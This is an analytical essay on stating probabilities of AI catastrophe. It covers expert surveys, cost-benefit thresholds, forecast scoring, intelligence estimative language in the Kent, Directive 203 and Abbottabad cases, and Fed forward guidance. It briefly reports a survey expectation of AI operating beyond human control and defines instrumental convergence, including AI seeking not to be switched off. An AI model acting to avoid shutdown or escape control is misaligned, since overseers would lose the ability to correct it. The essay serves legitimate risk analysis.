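AI has changed enormously since 2022, but newer estimates are no closer together, partly because they concern different events. The most carefully specified come from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what the panel said in May and June 2026. It considered a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panel members answered on two assumptions about progress up to 2030. If progress is slow, AI remains a capable assistant, and if it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median answers:

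| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are conditional probabilities, so neither row is anyone's overall estimate. An expert who held the median views and gave slow and rapid progress a 50% chance each would put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 6%. The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave that 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave 35%. A journalist could use the same survey to show either that experts are calmer than one might think or that they are more alarmed than the public.

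Other surveys give much higher figures for catastrophe. Scribner reproduces a chart from a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The chart puts the chance that dangerous AI capabilities cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%, if companies carry on as they are. That is more than twenty times the panel's figure for 2030 under rapid progress. The most likely explanation is that the 272 experts had in mind harm far less severe than 800 million deaths.

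The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports the answers of 111 people who work or have worked in national security, including current and former officials and military officers. Between April and July 2026, 40% of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10 million people by 2050. A third expected AI to be operating irretrievably beyond human control within ten years. So some people with government careers will give a probability when their names aren't published. But the respondents aren't a cross-section of officials. Nearly all had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

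*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before the talks at a 2026 Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was in the 40% to 60% band. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023 when asked the same question in slightly different words. People who attend such events are not typical, and AI had advanced considerably between the two surveys. In March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5%. AI accounted for about three percentage points of that, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper that first appeared in 2025.

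The format of the question can affect the answer even more than the choice of people. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance instead, the median was about 1 in 15 million. Perhaps people who type a percentage seldom consider going below 1%. A median that falls 750,000-fold when the answer format changes is poor evidence of what people believe about extinction.

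Another weakness of surveys of researchers is that those who dislike the question can refuse to answer. The 2023 survey went to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the danger of extinction for granted. If many sceptics did the same, the median of 5% is too high.

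A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The answers showed little of the fixation on extinction that people associate with the field, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. But this question doesn't measure probabilities, because a researcher could think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

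Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 78% of the AI experts he surveyed thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money, computing power and not being switched off. The views of experts who know the arguments don't necessarily deserve more weight, because people who find the arguments silly have little reason to study them. Those who do study them will therefore lean towards alarm even if the arguments are poor.

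### Acting without an agreed number

The obvious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to decide what to do about AI whether or not anyone can justify a probability, and that doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is low enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes a version of this argument, saying that even subjective estimates help governments set priorities.

A simple rule shows how low is low enough. Suppose a policy costs C. Suppose also that, if a catastrophe is otherwise coming, the policy averts a loss that is worth L on average. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, the policy is worth its cost when p × L is greater than C, or

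p > C / L.

Take a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and value each life at $1 million, which is low by the standards of rich countries. The total loss is $800 trillion. A programme of compulsory testing for AI models costs $50 billion and would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred, so L is $8 trillion. The threshold is

$50 billion / $8 trillion ≈ 0.6%.

The expert panel's medians for 2050 were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. Both are above the 0.6% threshold, so a minister who accepts the other inputs can approve the testing without deciding between them. A rough range is enough because the threshold is low. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) also argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

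If a long pause in AI development cost $5 trillion and prevented half of such catastrophes, L would be $400 trillion and the threshold would be 1.25%. That threshold falls between the panel's two medians, so the range no longer settles the question.

The rule also gives some meaning to the claim that every decision implies a probability. A minister who rejects the testing programme may be acting as though the risk were below 0.6%, even if she has never thought of a figure, or she may doubt that testing works. Others can infer her probability from her decision only if they know what she thinks the programme would cost and achieve.

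The survey of national security practitioners asked respondents for their probability of AI catastrophe and the highest probability they would accept for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61% gave a probability at or above their limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) calls this a majority of national security experts, but the figure leaves out anyone who skipped a question and includes people whose estimate equaled their limit. Still, it is sensible to ask an official both questions, because her answers show whether her policy fits her beliefs even if her probability is a guess. The heads of AI companies might find the questions awkward. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that several of them have given figures of about 10% to 25% while continuing to build AI, and asks what risk a benevolent planner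 would tolerate in return for faster growth.

The rule stops being useful if L has no limit. Some people count everyone who might ever live among the losses from extinction. C / L then falls almost to zero, and the rule justifies nearly any precaution at nearly any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. With a loss that large, an official's estimate of the probability makes no difference to the decision, so she has little reason to give one.

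A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows how much a policy would reduce the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reports an argument by Jacob Tsimerman, a fellow mathematician who has turned to AI safety. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk, but this calculation doesn't require one, because it depends only on the size of the reduction. That reduction is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. If they are right, no probability of catastrophe, however high, would justify the restrictions.

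Another reader of their essay argued that a baseline is harder to define for AI than for climate change. Climate policies can be compared with a world in which nobody cuts emissions, but it is hard to say what "no safety effort" would look like for AI, because companies want their products to follow instructions anyway. A p(doom) stated on its own does not show how much of that ordinary effort the speaker is assuming.

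Refusing to use numbers, though, favours people who are happy with things as they are, because a government that acts only on probabilities somebody can justify will leave the AI companies alone if nobody can justify any. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of justification belongs on those who want restrictions. They do favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The reader who challenged their confidence replied that policies should also be worthwhile if the risk is high, which seems fair. The two sides could probably agree on something cheap, like the testing programme, but they would still disagree about a pause. The right decision on a pause depends on where in the range the true probability lies, and the experts cannot tell them that.

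### What quiet years would show

Suppose two officials give numbers anyway. In 2026 Anna says there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, and Ben says 1%. Each thinks the risk stays constant from year to year. Five years pass without a catastrophe.

If Anna is right, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.8, so the chance of five is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.894. If Ben is right, it is the square root of 0.99, or about 0.995. The quiet years therefore favour Ben by

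0.995 / 0.894 ≈ 1.11 to 1.

Someone who first thought Anna and Ben equally likely to be right should now give Ben about a 53% chance. After ten years without a catastrophe, the ratio would be 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24 to 1, and Ben's chance would be 55%. If the yearly risks stayed the same, it would take about 140 years without a catastrophe to favour him by 20 to 1.

Voters may turn against Anna much sooner. But the quiet years would be even weaker evidence against her estimate if she thought the danger would start only when someone built superintelligence, perhaps in the eighth year. Both officials would then have expected five quiet years, so those years would give voters no reason to favor either estimate.

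Forecasters usually judge a prediction with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. After ten quiet years, the scores are

Anna: (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04

Ben: (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001.

Ben scores much better if the catastrophe doesn't happen. If it does, Anna does better, with 0.64 to Ben's 0.98 (lower is better), but there may be no survivors to calculate the scores.

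Suppose that Anna's 20% was exactly right. She would still have a four in five chance of getting a worse score than Ben, and an official who wanted the best chance of a good score in 2036 would say zero. Anna's better judgement would show only over many similar forecasts, where she would average 0.16 and Ben about 0.196. Researchers can score intelligence analysts this way because analysts forecast many events that happen or fail to happen within months, but Anna and Ben have only one forecast each.

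### Adding forecasts that come due sooner

One remedy is for officials to give short-term forecasts as well. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes something similar for forecasters in general, with tournaments that would hold them strictly accountable for short-term accuracy while also addressing threats to human survival. If Anna had made 30 forecasts about AI for the next two years, voters would at least know by 2028 whether she understood the technology.

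One suitable question is how long a software task an AI model can complete with 80% reliability. The research group METR measures this in hours of skilled human work, and in April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Anyone will be able to score those forecasts in January.

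Other questions suit officials less well. The expert panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A minister who gave such a forecast could make it come true by imposing a restriction herself. Deciding whether a restriction counts is also harder than it looks. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the company had already released them.

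Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting milestones like these, as long as the milestones are meaningful. When they wrote, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it was of little use to policymakers, because the question defined parity by marks in graduate exams.

It is much less clear that someone good at short-term forecasts is also good at estimating the chance of catastrophe. By 2025 the organisers of the 2022 tournament could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk.

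This doesn't show that short-term skill is useless. Experts and superforecasters were nearly equally accurate overall, so there was little difference in skill to correlate with anything. Many of the questions also had little to do with AI, such as those about hydrogen prices and carbon capture.

The two groups' forecasts did differ in accuracy on AI itself. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance by AI at the Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters had said 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another worried group, three-quarters of whom gave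 more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something "extremely bad", such as extinction. The group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on tests of AI's ability to do AI research.

People who worry about AI catastrophe have a respectable record on how fast AI improves, but they are also worried about what it will do. If a minister says that superintelligence is 40% likely within ten years and that catastrophe is 50% likely if it comes, short-term forecasts can test her grasp of the 40%. They are very little help in testing the 50%, because someone can correctly predict every exam that AI will pass and still be wrong about whether it would kill anyone.

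An official can still say in advance how near-term events would change her estimate. The expert who put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 6% would raise it to 10% if progress to 2030 was rapid and lower it to 2% if progress was slow. A minister who shared those views could state all three figures now. In 2030 an interviewer could ask for her new figure and compare it with the one she had promised. She might still be wrong about the danger, but she would have to explain herself if she stayed at 6%.

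## US intelligence: fixed probability words and the search for bin Laden

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies warned the government that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer jolted the planner, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

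Kent then put the same question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed to the wording. One had meant 20%, another 80%, and the others something in between. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, his 1964 essay for a CIA journal, Kent recalls that their disagreement shook him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The estimate was the 29th in its series, and he wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing on sentences without agreeing on what they meant.

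The attack never came, which favours the member who had 20% in mind over the one who had 80% in mind by four to one. But the board had published neither figure, so nobody could learn from the episode whose judgement to trust next time.

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a chart. They began with eleven phrases and assigned odds to each, but decided that no reader would notice such fine distinctions. For their second version, they set five levels of odds first and then gave each a phrase. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin on either side. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled that it must never take an adjective, which excluded "serious possibility".

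The estimates never included the chart. Kent disparagingly called his opponents "poets". They thought a writer could convey only a general sense of such uncertain matters, and argued that many readers were poets too and would miss any greater precision. Kent admitted that they were right about the readers. He also could not stop the head of an agency from writing a forbidden phrase into the final draft.

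He admitted that analysts like vague phrases such as "serious possibility" because they can sound definite without taking responsibility for a judgement. But he also saw that analysts could rarely refuse a request by saying that something was impossible to estimate. Their clients would reply that they needed the figure for planning and would otherwise have to get it from people who knew less. A minister who declines to give her p(doom) on television is in a similar position, because the presenter can easily find another guest who will give one.

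### Directive 203 and the British yardstick

Kent's idea became an official rule half a century later. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress demanded better standards of analysis, and the agencies adopted Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, issued a later version, *Analytic Standards* (2015). It prescribes a fixed set of probability words, each with a numerical range. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick.

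| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
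| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American ranges touch, so an event with a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps between them, presumably to discourage arguments about whether 78% is "likely" or "highly likely", but the gaps also leave no term for exactly 50%. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Kent would have objected to the British phrase because it gives "possibility" an adjective.

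Both governments also ask analysts for a confidence level, a rating of how good the evidence behind an estimate is. Someone about to toss a fair coin can give heads a 50% chance with high confidence. An analyst who has heard one rumour that a foreign leader is ill might also put the chance of illness at 50%, but with low confidence. Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence, because readers easily take "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" to mean "an attack is very likely". British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

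The directive also requires analysts to tell the people they serve when two agencies disagree significantly. Analysts must explain how a new judgement compares with their earlier published ones, and must not avoid a hard judgement merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. If ministers also had to compare their new judgements with earlier ones, Narayan would have had to say in December whether his worry about extinction was a change from September.

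Neither scale has changed much lately. Amendments to the US directive since 2015 have covered matters such as annual training and an ombudsman for analysts, and the US Intelligence Community website dates the latest revision to June 2023. The British guidance dates from March 2025, and its web page showed no later update in June 2026. Whether analysts follow the rules is less clear. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief thinks they seldom consult the seven-point scale in daily work, where much of the best analysis goes out in an email or a phone call. He has also sat through debates over "likely" versus "very likely" when the client would have been content with either.

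Officials deliberately chose words over figures. The British guidance says a figure such as 55% would make a judgement look too precise, since most intelligence doesn't rest on quantitative data. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA military analyst, remembers "a real injunction" against numbers for the same reason, in WUSF's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), so he was surprised to learn that people had given President Obama numbers in 2011.

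### The compound in Abbottabad

In 2010 the CIA followed a courier who had once worked for Osama bin Laden to a large walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The compound had no telephone or internet connection, the residents burned their rubbish, and one of the families never left. The CIA had no informant inside, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, recalls in CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid* that the case was entirely circumstantial.

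Late that year, according to Morell, the analysts told Obama there was a "high probability" that the courier was sheltering bin Laden. Time's *How It Went Down* reports that the CIA team was 60% confident that December. If both accounts are right, "high probability" meant 60%, and a president who took it to mean 85% would have overestimated the analysts' confidence, the opposite of the State Department's mistake.

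By the following spring his advisers were giving him numerical probabilities. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects these estimates from journalists' books. The leader of the CIA team went as high as 95%, most people said about 80%, Morell said 60%, and some said 40% or even 30%. Accounts differ on the lowest estimate. emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011) quotes a report by Bob Woodward that Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, said about 40%. In a radio interview with BTPM (2012), Mark Bowden, who wrote one of the books, put the lowest estimate at 20%.

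So senior officials do state personal probabilities, at least to a president in private. Some avoided them even then. John Brennan, Obama's homeland security adviser, says he told the president he was "very confident" it was bin Laden (*Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*, by Perry, draws on Brennan's interview and other oral histories). Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the raid, thought the chance was at least 60% but says the figure hardly mattered to him, because his men would fly the same mission either way.

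Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and Robert Gates, his defence secretary, remembers him calling the odds "a 50/50 crapshoot any way you look at it". A week after the raid, Obama told the television programme 60 Minutes that it had been "a 55-45 situation". Bin Laden was there, and American forces killed him on 2 May 2011, Pakistani time.

Friedman, a political scientist, and Zeckhauser, an economist, think that Obama misread what he heard. They argue that for someone who has to act now, a range of probabilities always amounts to a single figure. Imagine two urns, one with 40 red balls in a hundred and the other with 80. You win a prize if you draw a red ball, but you can't tell the urns apart. Your chance of winning is

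½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.6, or 60%.

It therefore makes sense to bet exactly as you would on one urn with 60 red balls. If you had reason to think you were twice as likely to be holding the urn with more red balls, the figure would be 67%. Most people would still pay to swap the pair for one urn whose contents they know, which Friedman and Zeckhauser regard as a mistake. A president can reasonably demand better odds before acting because a failed raid would be terrible, but that doesn't make bin Laden any less likely to be there.

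The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, well above an even chance. Friedman and Zeckhauser would put the probability higher still, because they attribute the 40% estimate to a "Red Team", a group whose job was to pick holes in the evidence. Without that estimate, the average is 78%. On their reading, Obama relied most on the estimates that deserved the least weight.

That reading has two weak points. First, Morell describes the CIA's Red Teams differently. In one, four trusted analysts from outside the counterterrorism centre reviewed all the intelligence and reported, in his words, "We think he's there", though with less confidence than the analysts on the case. They would presumably have put the probability above 50%. Second, the 40% may have come from Leiter, or from others who weren't told to be sceptical, in which case there is much less reason to discount it.

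It is also doubtful that "50/50" was Obama's estimate. *The Point Of Probabilities*, on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that he reached any such figure and argues that he was saying he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Friedman and Zeckhauser themselves point out that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I don't know". "Any way you look at it" may also have covered the whole operation, including the helicopters, so it is unclear which event the number referred to.

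### Averaging the estimates, or asking why they differ

Averaging analysts' estimates is right only if they have all seen the same evidence. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, two analysts both start out thinking there is a 5% chance that one country will attack its neighbour this year. Each then learns something the other doesn't know. One finds out that the country is secretly importing weapons, and raises her estimate to 30%. The other finds out that the country's air force is holding large unannounced exercises, and goes up to 40%.

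The average is 35%. But each analyst has found a separate reason for alarm, and someone who knew both would be more worried than either. If the two discoveries are independent, the arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, so the weapons multiplied the odds by about 8.1. A 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3, so the exercises multiplied them by about 12.7. Together they give

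1/19 × 8.1 × 12.7 ≈ 5.4, or a probability of about 84%.

A decision-maker who averaged the two estimates would think war unlikely, while one who asked the analysts what they knew would think it very likely. A decision-maker who saw only the estimates could also overestimate the risk. If both analysts relied on the same informant, a second high estimate would add nothing to the first, and if the informant was lying, both would be worthless.

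In the Abbottabad meetings, Morell thought that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and that their estimates differed because of their past experience. Averaging the estimates would therefore not have discarded any evidence. But Morell had been at the CIA when it got Iraq's weapons wrong, and he told Obama that he was deliberately keeping his figure low. A listener needed to know about that adjustment. Suppose Morell thought the evidence supported 80% and subtracted 20 points because of Iraq. A president who didn't know that, and who also remembered Iraq, might subtract another 20 for the same reason and end up at 40%.

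Obama also could not tell from the spread whether it was worth waiting. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report an estimate's "responsiveness", meaning how far it might move if they had more time. They imagine an agency that puts the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70%. In one version, its estimate in a month will be 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely. In another, the agency has a 35% chance of confirming within a month that he is there, a 15% chance of ruling him out, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. Today's estimate is the same in both versions, but the president has a much better reason to wait in the second, provided that bin Laden is unlikely to leave in the meantime.

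On the radio, Friedman suggested that the advisers might have told the president that the chance was 65%, that their personal estimates ranged from 40% to 95%, and that better evidence was unlikely after nine months of watching and some 40 reviews. The interviewer objected that a president would then ask who had given the low figure. "It would and it should," Friedman replied. His suggestion is looser than the article's recommendation, which is to give one figure and one statement of how much new information could change it. The looser version seems better, because a president who hears only 65% has no reason to ask about Iraq.

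### What happens when analysts use numbers

Two kinds of evidence bear on the old fear that numbers mislead. In a 2014 study, the psychologist David Mandel and the former intelligence manager Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports with what happened. Analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability. They were very good at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Their calibration was good too, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often the events occurred fairly well. Their main fault was underconfidence, because events they thought probable happened even more often than they said. They were more underconfident on the harder questions and on those that mattered most for policy.

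The result undermines the claim that judgements about world politics are too imprecise to express as numbers, though some of the questions were easy and the forecasts came from one government's analysts. It also suggests that professionals who expect criticism move their probabilities towards 50%, as Morell did.

The other evidence concerns the people who receive the estimates. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals descriptions of hypothetical operations, with the chances stated in words for some and in numbers for others. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. This is evidence against Pollack's worry that numbers create false certainty, which would have made people readier to act.

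The same researchers also found that when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, asking for numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating. The Canadian analysts were underconfident, perhaps because they were working on their own subjects and had practice. A politician who is asked for her p(doom) in an interview has probably never scored a forecast, and she resembles the weaker participants more than the Canadian analysts. Giving a number may therefore harm her own judgement more than it harms her listeners.

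### Covid's origin, and a director with a known opinion

The public could see these conventions in the American assessments of where Covid-19 came from. In August 2021 the ODNI published a summary of the agencies' views. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint estimates, judged with low confidence that the virus had most likely reached people through an infected animal. One agency, later identified as the FBI, judged with moderate confidence that a laboratory incident was most likely. Analysts at three others couldn't agree on either explanation. The Department of Energy later came to favor the laboratory explanation with low confidence. The CIA remained undecided until January 2025, when it announced, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one.

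Listeners could infer less from this than the headlines implied, because with only two explanations, "more likely" means anything above 50%. An agency that put the chance of a laboratory origin at 48% would have appeared to be on the opposite side from one that put it at 52%. The announcements also combined a confidence level and a judgement of likelihood in the same sentence, contrary to Directive 203's instructions to analysts. German newspapers reported in 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had privately given a more specific estimate in 2020, an 80% to 95% chance of a laboratory origin.

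Counting agencies doesn't help much either, since they shared most of their evidence. Knowing why they differed would be more useful. The ODNI reported in 2023 that the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin for different reasons. The two judgements together are stronger than either alone if those reasons were independent, as with the weapons and the air force exercises, but not if each agency thought the other's reason was poor.

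John Ratcliffe became director of the CIA two days before its announcement. In 2023, as a former director of national intelligence, he had told a House subcommittee that a laboratory leak was the only explanation credibly supported by intelligence, science and common sense. Anyone who remembered this had reason to wonder whether the CIA was announcing its own view or his.

Suppose a listener starts out thinking the laboratory explanation is 50% likely. She thinks that analysts free of pressure would conclude "laboratory" 70% of the time if it was true and 30% of the time if it was false. Their conclusion should then raise her probability to 70%. If she thinks instead that analysts would go along with their director most of the time, so that the figures are 95% and 85%, the same conclusion should raise her probability only to about 53%.

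The timing suggests that she should be less suspicious than that. Officials told reporters that the review had begun under Ratcliffe's predecessor, William Burns, and was complete before Ratcliffe arrived. It re-examined existing evidence. Ratcliffe released it, and he might have kept quiet about a review that favoured an animal origin. But as long as there was only one review, his choice to publish doesn't weaken its finding, as it would if he had been able to order several and pick the one he liked.

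Few people follow the news closely enough to work that out, and Ratcliffe's testimony made the agency's estimate easier to dismiss even if no analyst had heard of the testimony. Stating a personal view can therefore harm the speaker's institution as well as the speaker. The AI Security Institute would have run the same risk if Irving had stated his 50% estimate while he worked there.

An institution's estimate is worth more than its director's only if its staff can disagree with him. That has become harder in Washington. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that intelligence staff are learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs. In November 2026, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026) reported that the CIA, still under Ratcliffe, was reluctant to lend staff to the National Intelligence Council. If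 the council is short of analysts from the largest agencies, it will find it harder to tell a president who disagrees with an estimate and why.

### Using the same rules for AI

The scales distinguish poorly between low probabilities of AI catastrophe. In American estimative language, the 3% that experts gave for extinction in the 2022 forecasting tournament is "remote". The superforecasters' 0.38% is below the bottom of the table, but an analyst would probably call it "remote" too. Friedman and Zeckhauser make the same complaint about nuclear risks, where "remote" might mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. Such differences can determine whether a long pause in AI development is justified, so a minister who hears only "remote" can't judge whether to support one.

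At higher probabilities, the words are too reassuring. An official who gives AI catastrophe a 40% chance would have to call it "unlikely" under Directive 203. Kent wrote in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that "improbable" makes it sound like something to forget about. He proposed using a few more words, though a number would be simpler.

The letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute uses "could" and "highly uncertain", which fits Kent's rules surprisingly well. Kent reserved "possible" for important events that nobody can put odds on, and hoped the word would prompt readers to make contingency plans. He lists "could" as a proper synonym. The British guidance is stricter, and tells analysts to avoid terms such as "might" that imply a judgement without making clear what it is. A research institute doesn't have to write like an intelligence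 agency, but the prime minister could fairly ask its directors to place their judgement on the yardstick or say plainly that they can't.

Officials talking about AI could adopt other parts of the system more easily. An official can state her probability separately from her view of the evidence, such as "about 10%, and I have low confidence in that because nobody has a good way to test it." She can also say how much new research might change her estimate, since the case for waiting before regulating AI depends on how much another year of research would teach anyone. If her advisers disagree, she can say so and explain whether they have seen different evidence or started from different assumptions. Different assumptions probably account for much of the gap between the tournament's two groups, since months of argument hardly narrowed it. Averaging the two groups' estimates would hide that difference.

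A minister can't easily reproduce the setting in which intelligence analysts give their judgments. Analysts usually write for a small number of clients who can call them in and ask questions. Before the raid, Brennan told a meeting of deputies that if bin Laden turned out not to be there, it would not be an intelligence failure. Everyone in the room could accept that because they had seen how thin the evidence was. A minister on breakfast television has no such understanding with her audience and no time to discuss the evidence with them.

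Fixed probability words can also be used in public. The UK government has explained that British Defence Intelligence used the yardstick's language in its public updates on the war in Ukraine. But those updates gave an organisation's assessments, colleagues could check the wording, and readers could interpret it using a published scale. A minister who says "unlikely" in an interview may mean the word as the yardstick defines it or in its everyday sense.

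Whether bin Laden was in the compound is also a different kind of question from whether AI will cause a catastrophe. He either was there or wasn't, and better spying could in principle have settled the matter. Kent separated questions like that from questions about what a foreign government will do when it hasn't yet decided, which no amount of spying could answer. AI catastrophe is mostly a question of the second kind, because it depends on decisions that people haven't yet made, including the officials whom interviewers ask for a probability.

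## The Federal Reserve: individual forecasts beside a committee's decision

Officials at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, routinely give numerical forecasts of things they will later help decide. Its rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), has 19 participants when there are no vacancies: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks. About eight times a year, they agree on a range for short-term interest rates and issue a single statement. Between meetings, any of them can explain publicly why they are more worried about the economy than their colleagues, and few people take this as a sign that the Fed is failing.

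Early in Alan Greenspan's time as chairman, which began in 1987, the Fed changed its interest rate target without telling the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh’s task forces are set to transform the Fed*. It later added statements, minutes, press conferences and published forecasts. In 2026 a new chairman, Kevin Warsh, began to undo some of these changes.

### Forecasts and promises

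Forward guidance is what a central bank says publicly about the likely future course of its interest rates. It matters because a company deciding whether to build a factory cares about the cost of borrowing over many years. After the Fed cut its rate almost to zero in 2008 and could hardly go lower, it began using forward guidance to bring down long-term borrowing costs.

In a 2012 paper, the economists Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans, Jonas Fisher and Alejandro Justiniano divided forward guidance into two kinds. In Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, officials forecast how the economy will develop and how they will probably respond. In Odyssean guidance, they commit to a policy in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. For example, a central bank can promise to keep rates low even if it will later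 be tempted to raise them.

Listeners can't always tell whether the Fed is making a forecast or a promise. In August 2011 the FOMC said that economic conditions would probably warrant exceptionally low rates at least until the middle of 2013. A shop owner who took this as a forecast would expect two more bad years and put off hiring, but if she took it as a promise that credit would stay cheap after the slump ended, she might hire at once. Campbell and his colleagues found that when the Fed signalled higher rates than people expected, private forecasters tended to lower their predictions of unemployment. Higher rates by themselves should raise unemployment, so the forecasters seem to have taken the signal as good news about the economy.

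### Nineteen dots

Four times a year since 2012, the Fed has also published a chart of its officials' individual views on interest rates (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). This "dot plot" is part of the Summary of Economic Projections, which also covers growth, unemployment and inflation. Each participant contributes one anonymous dot for the end of each year.

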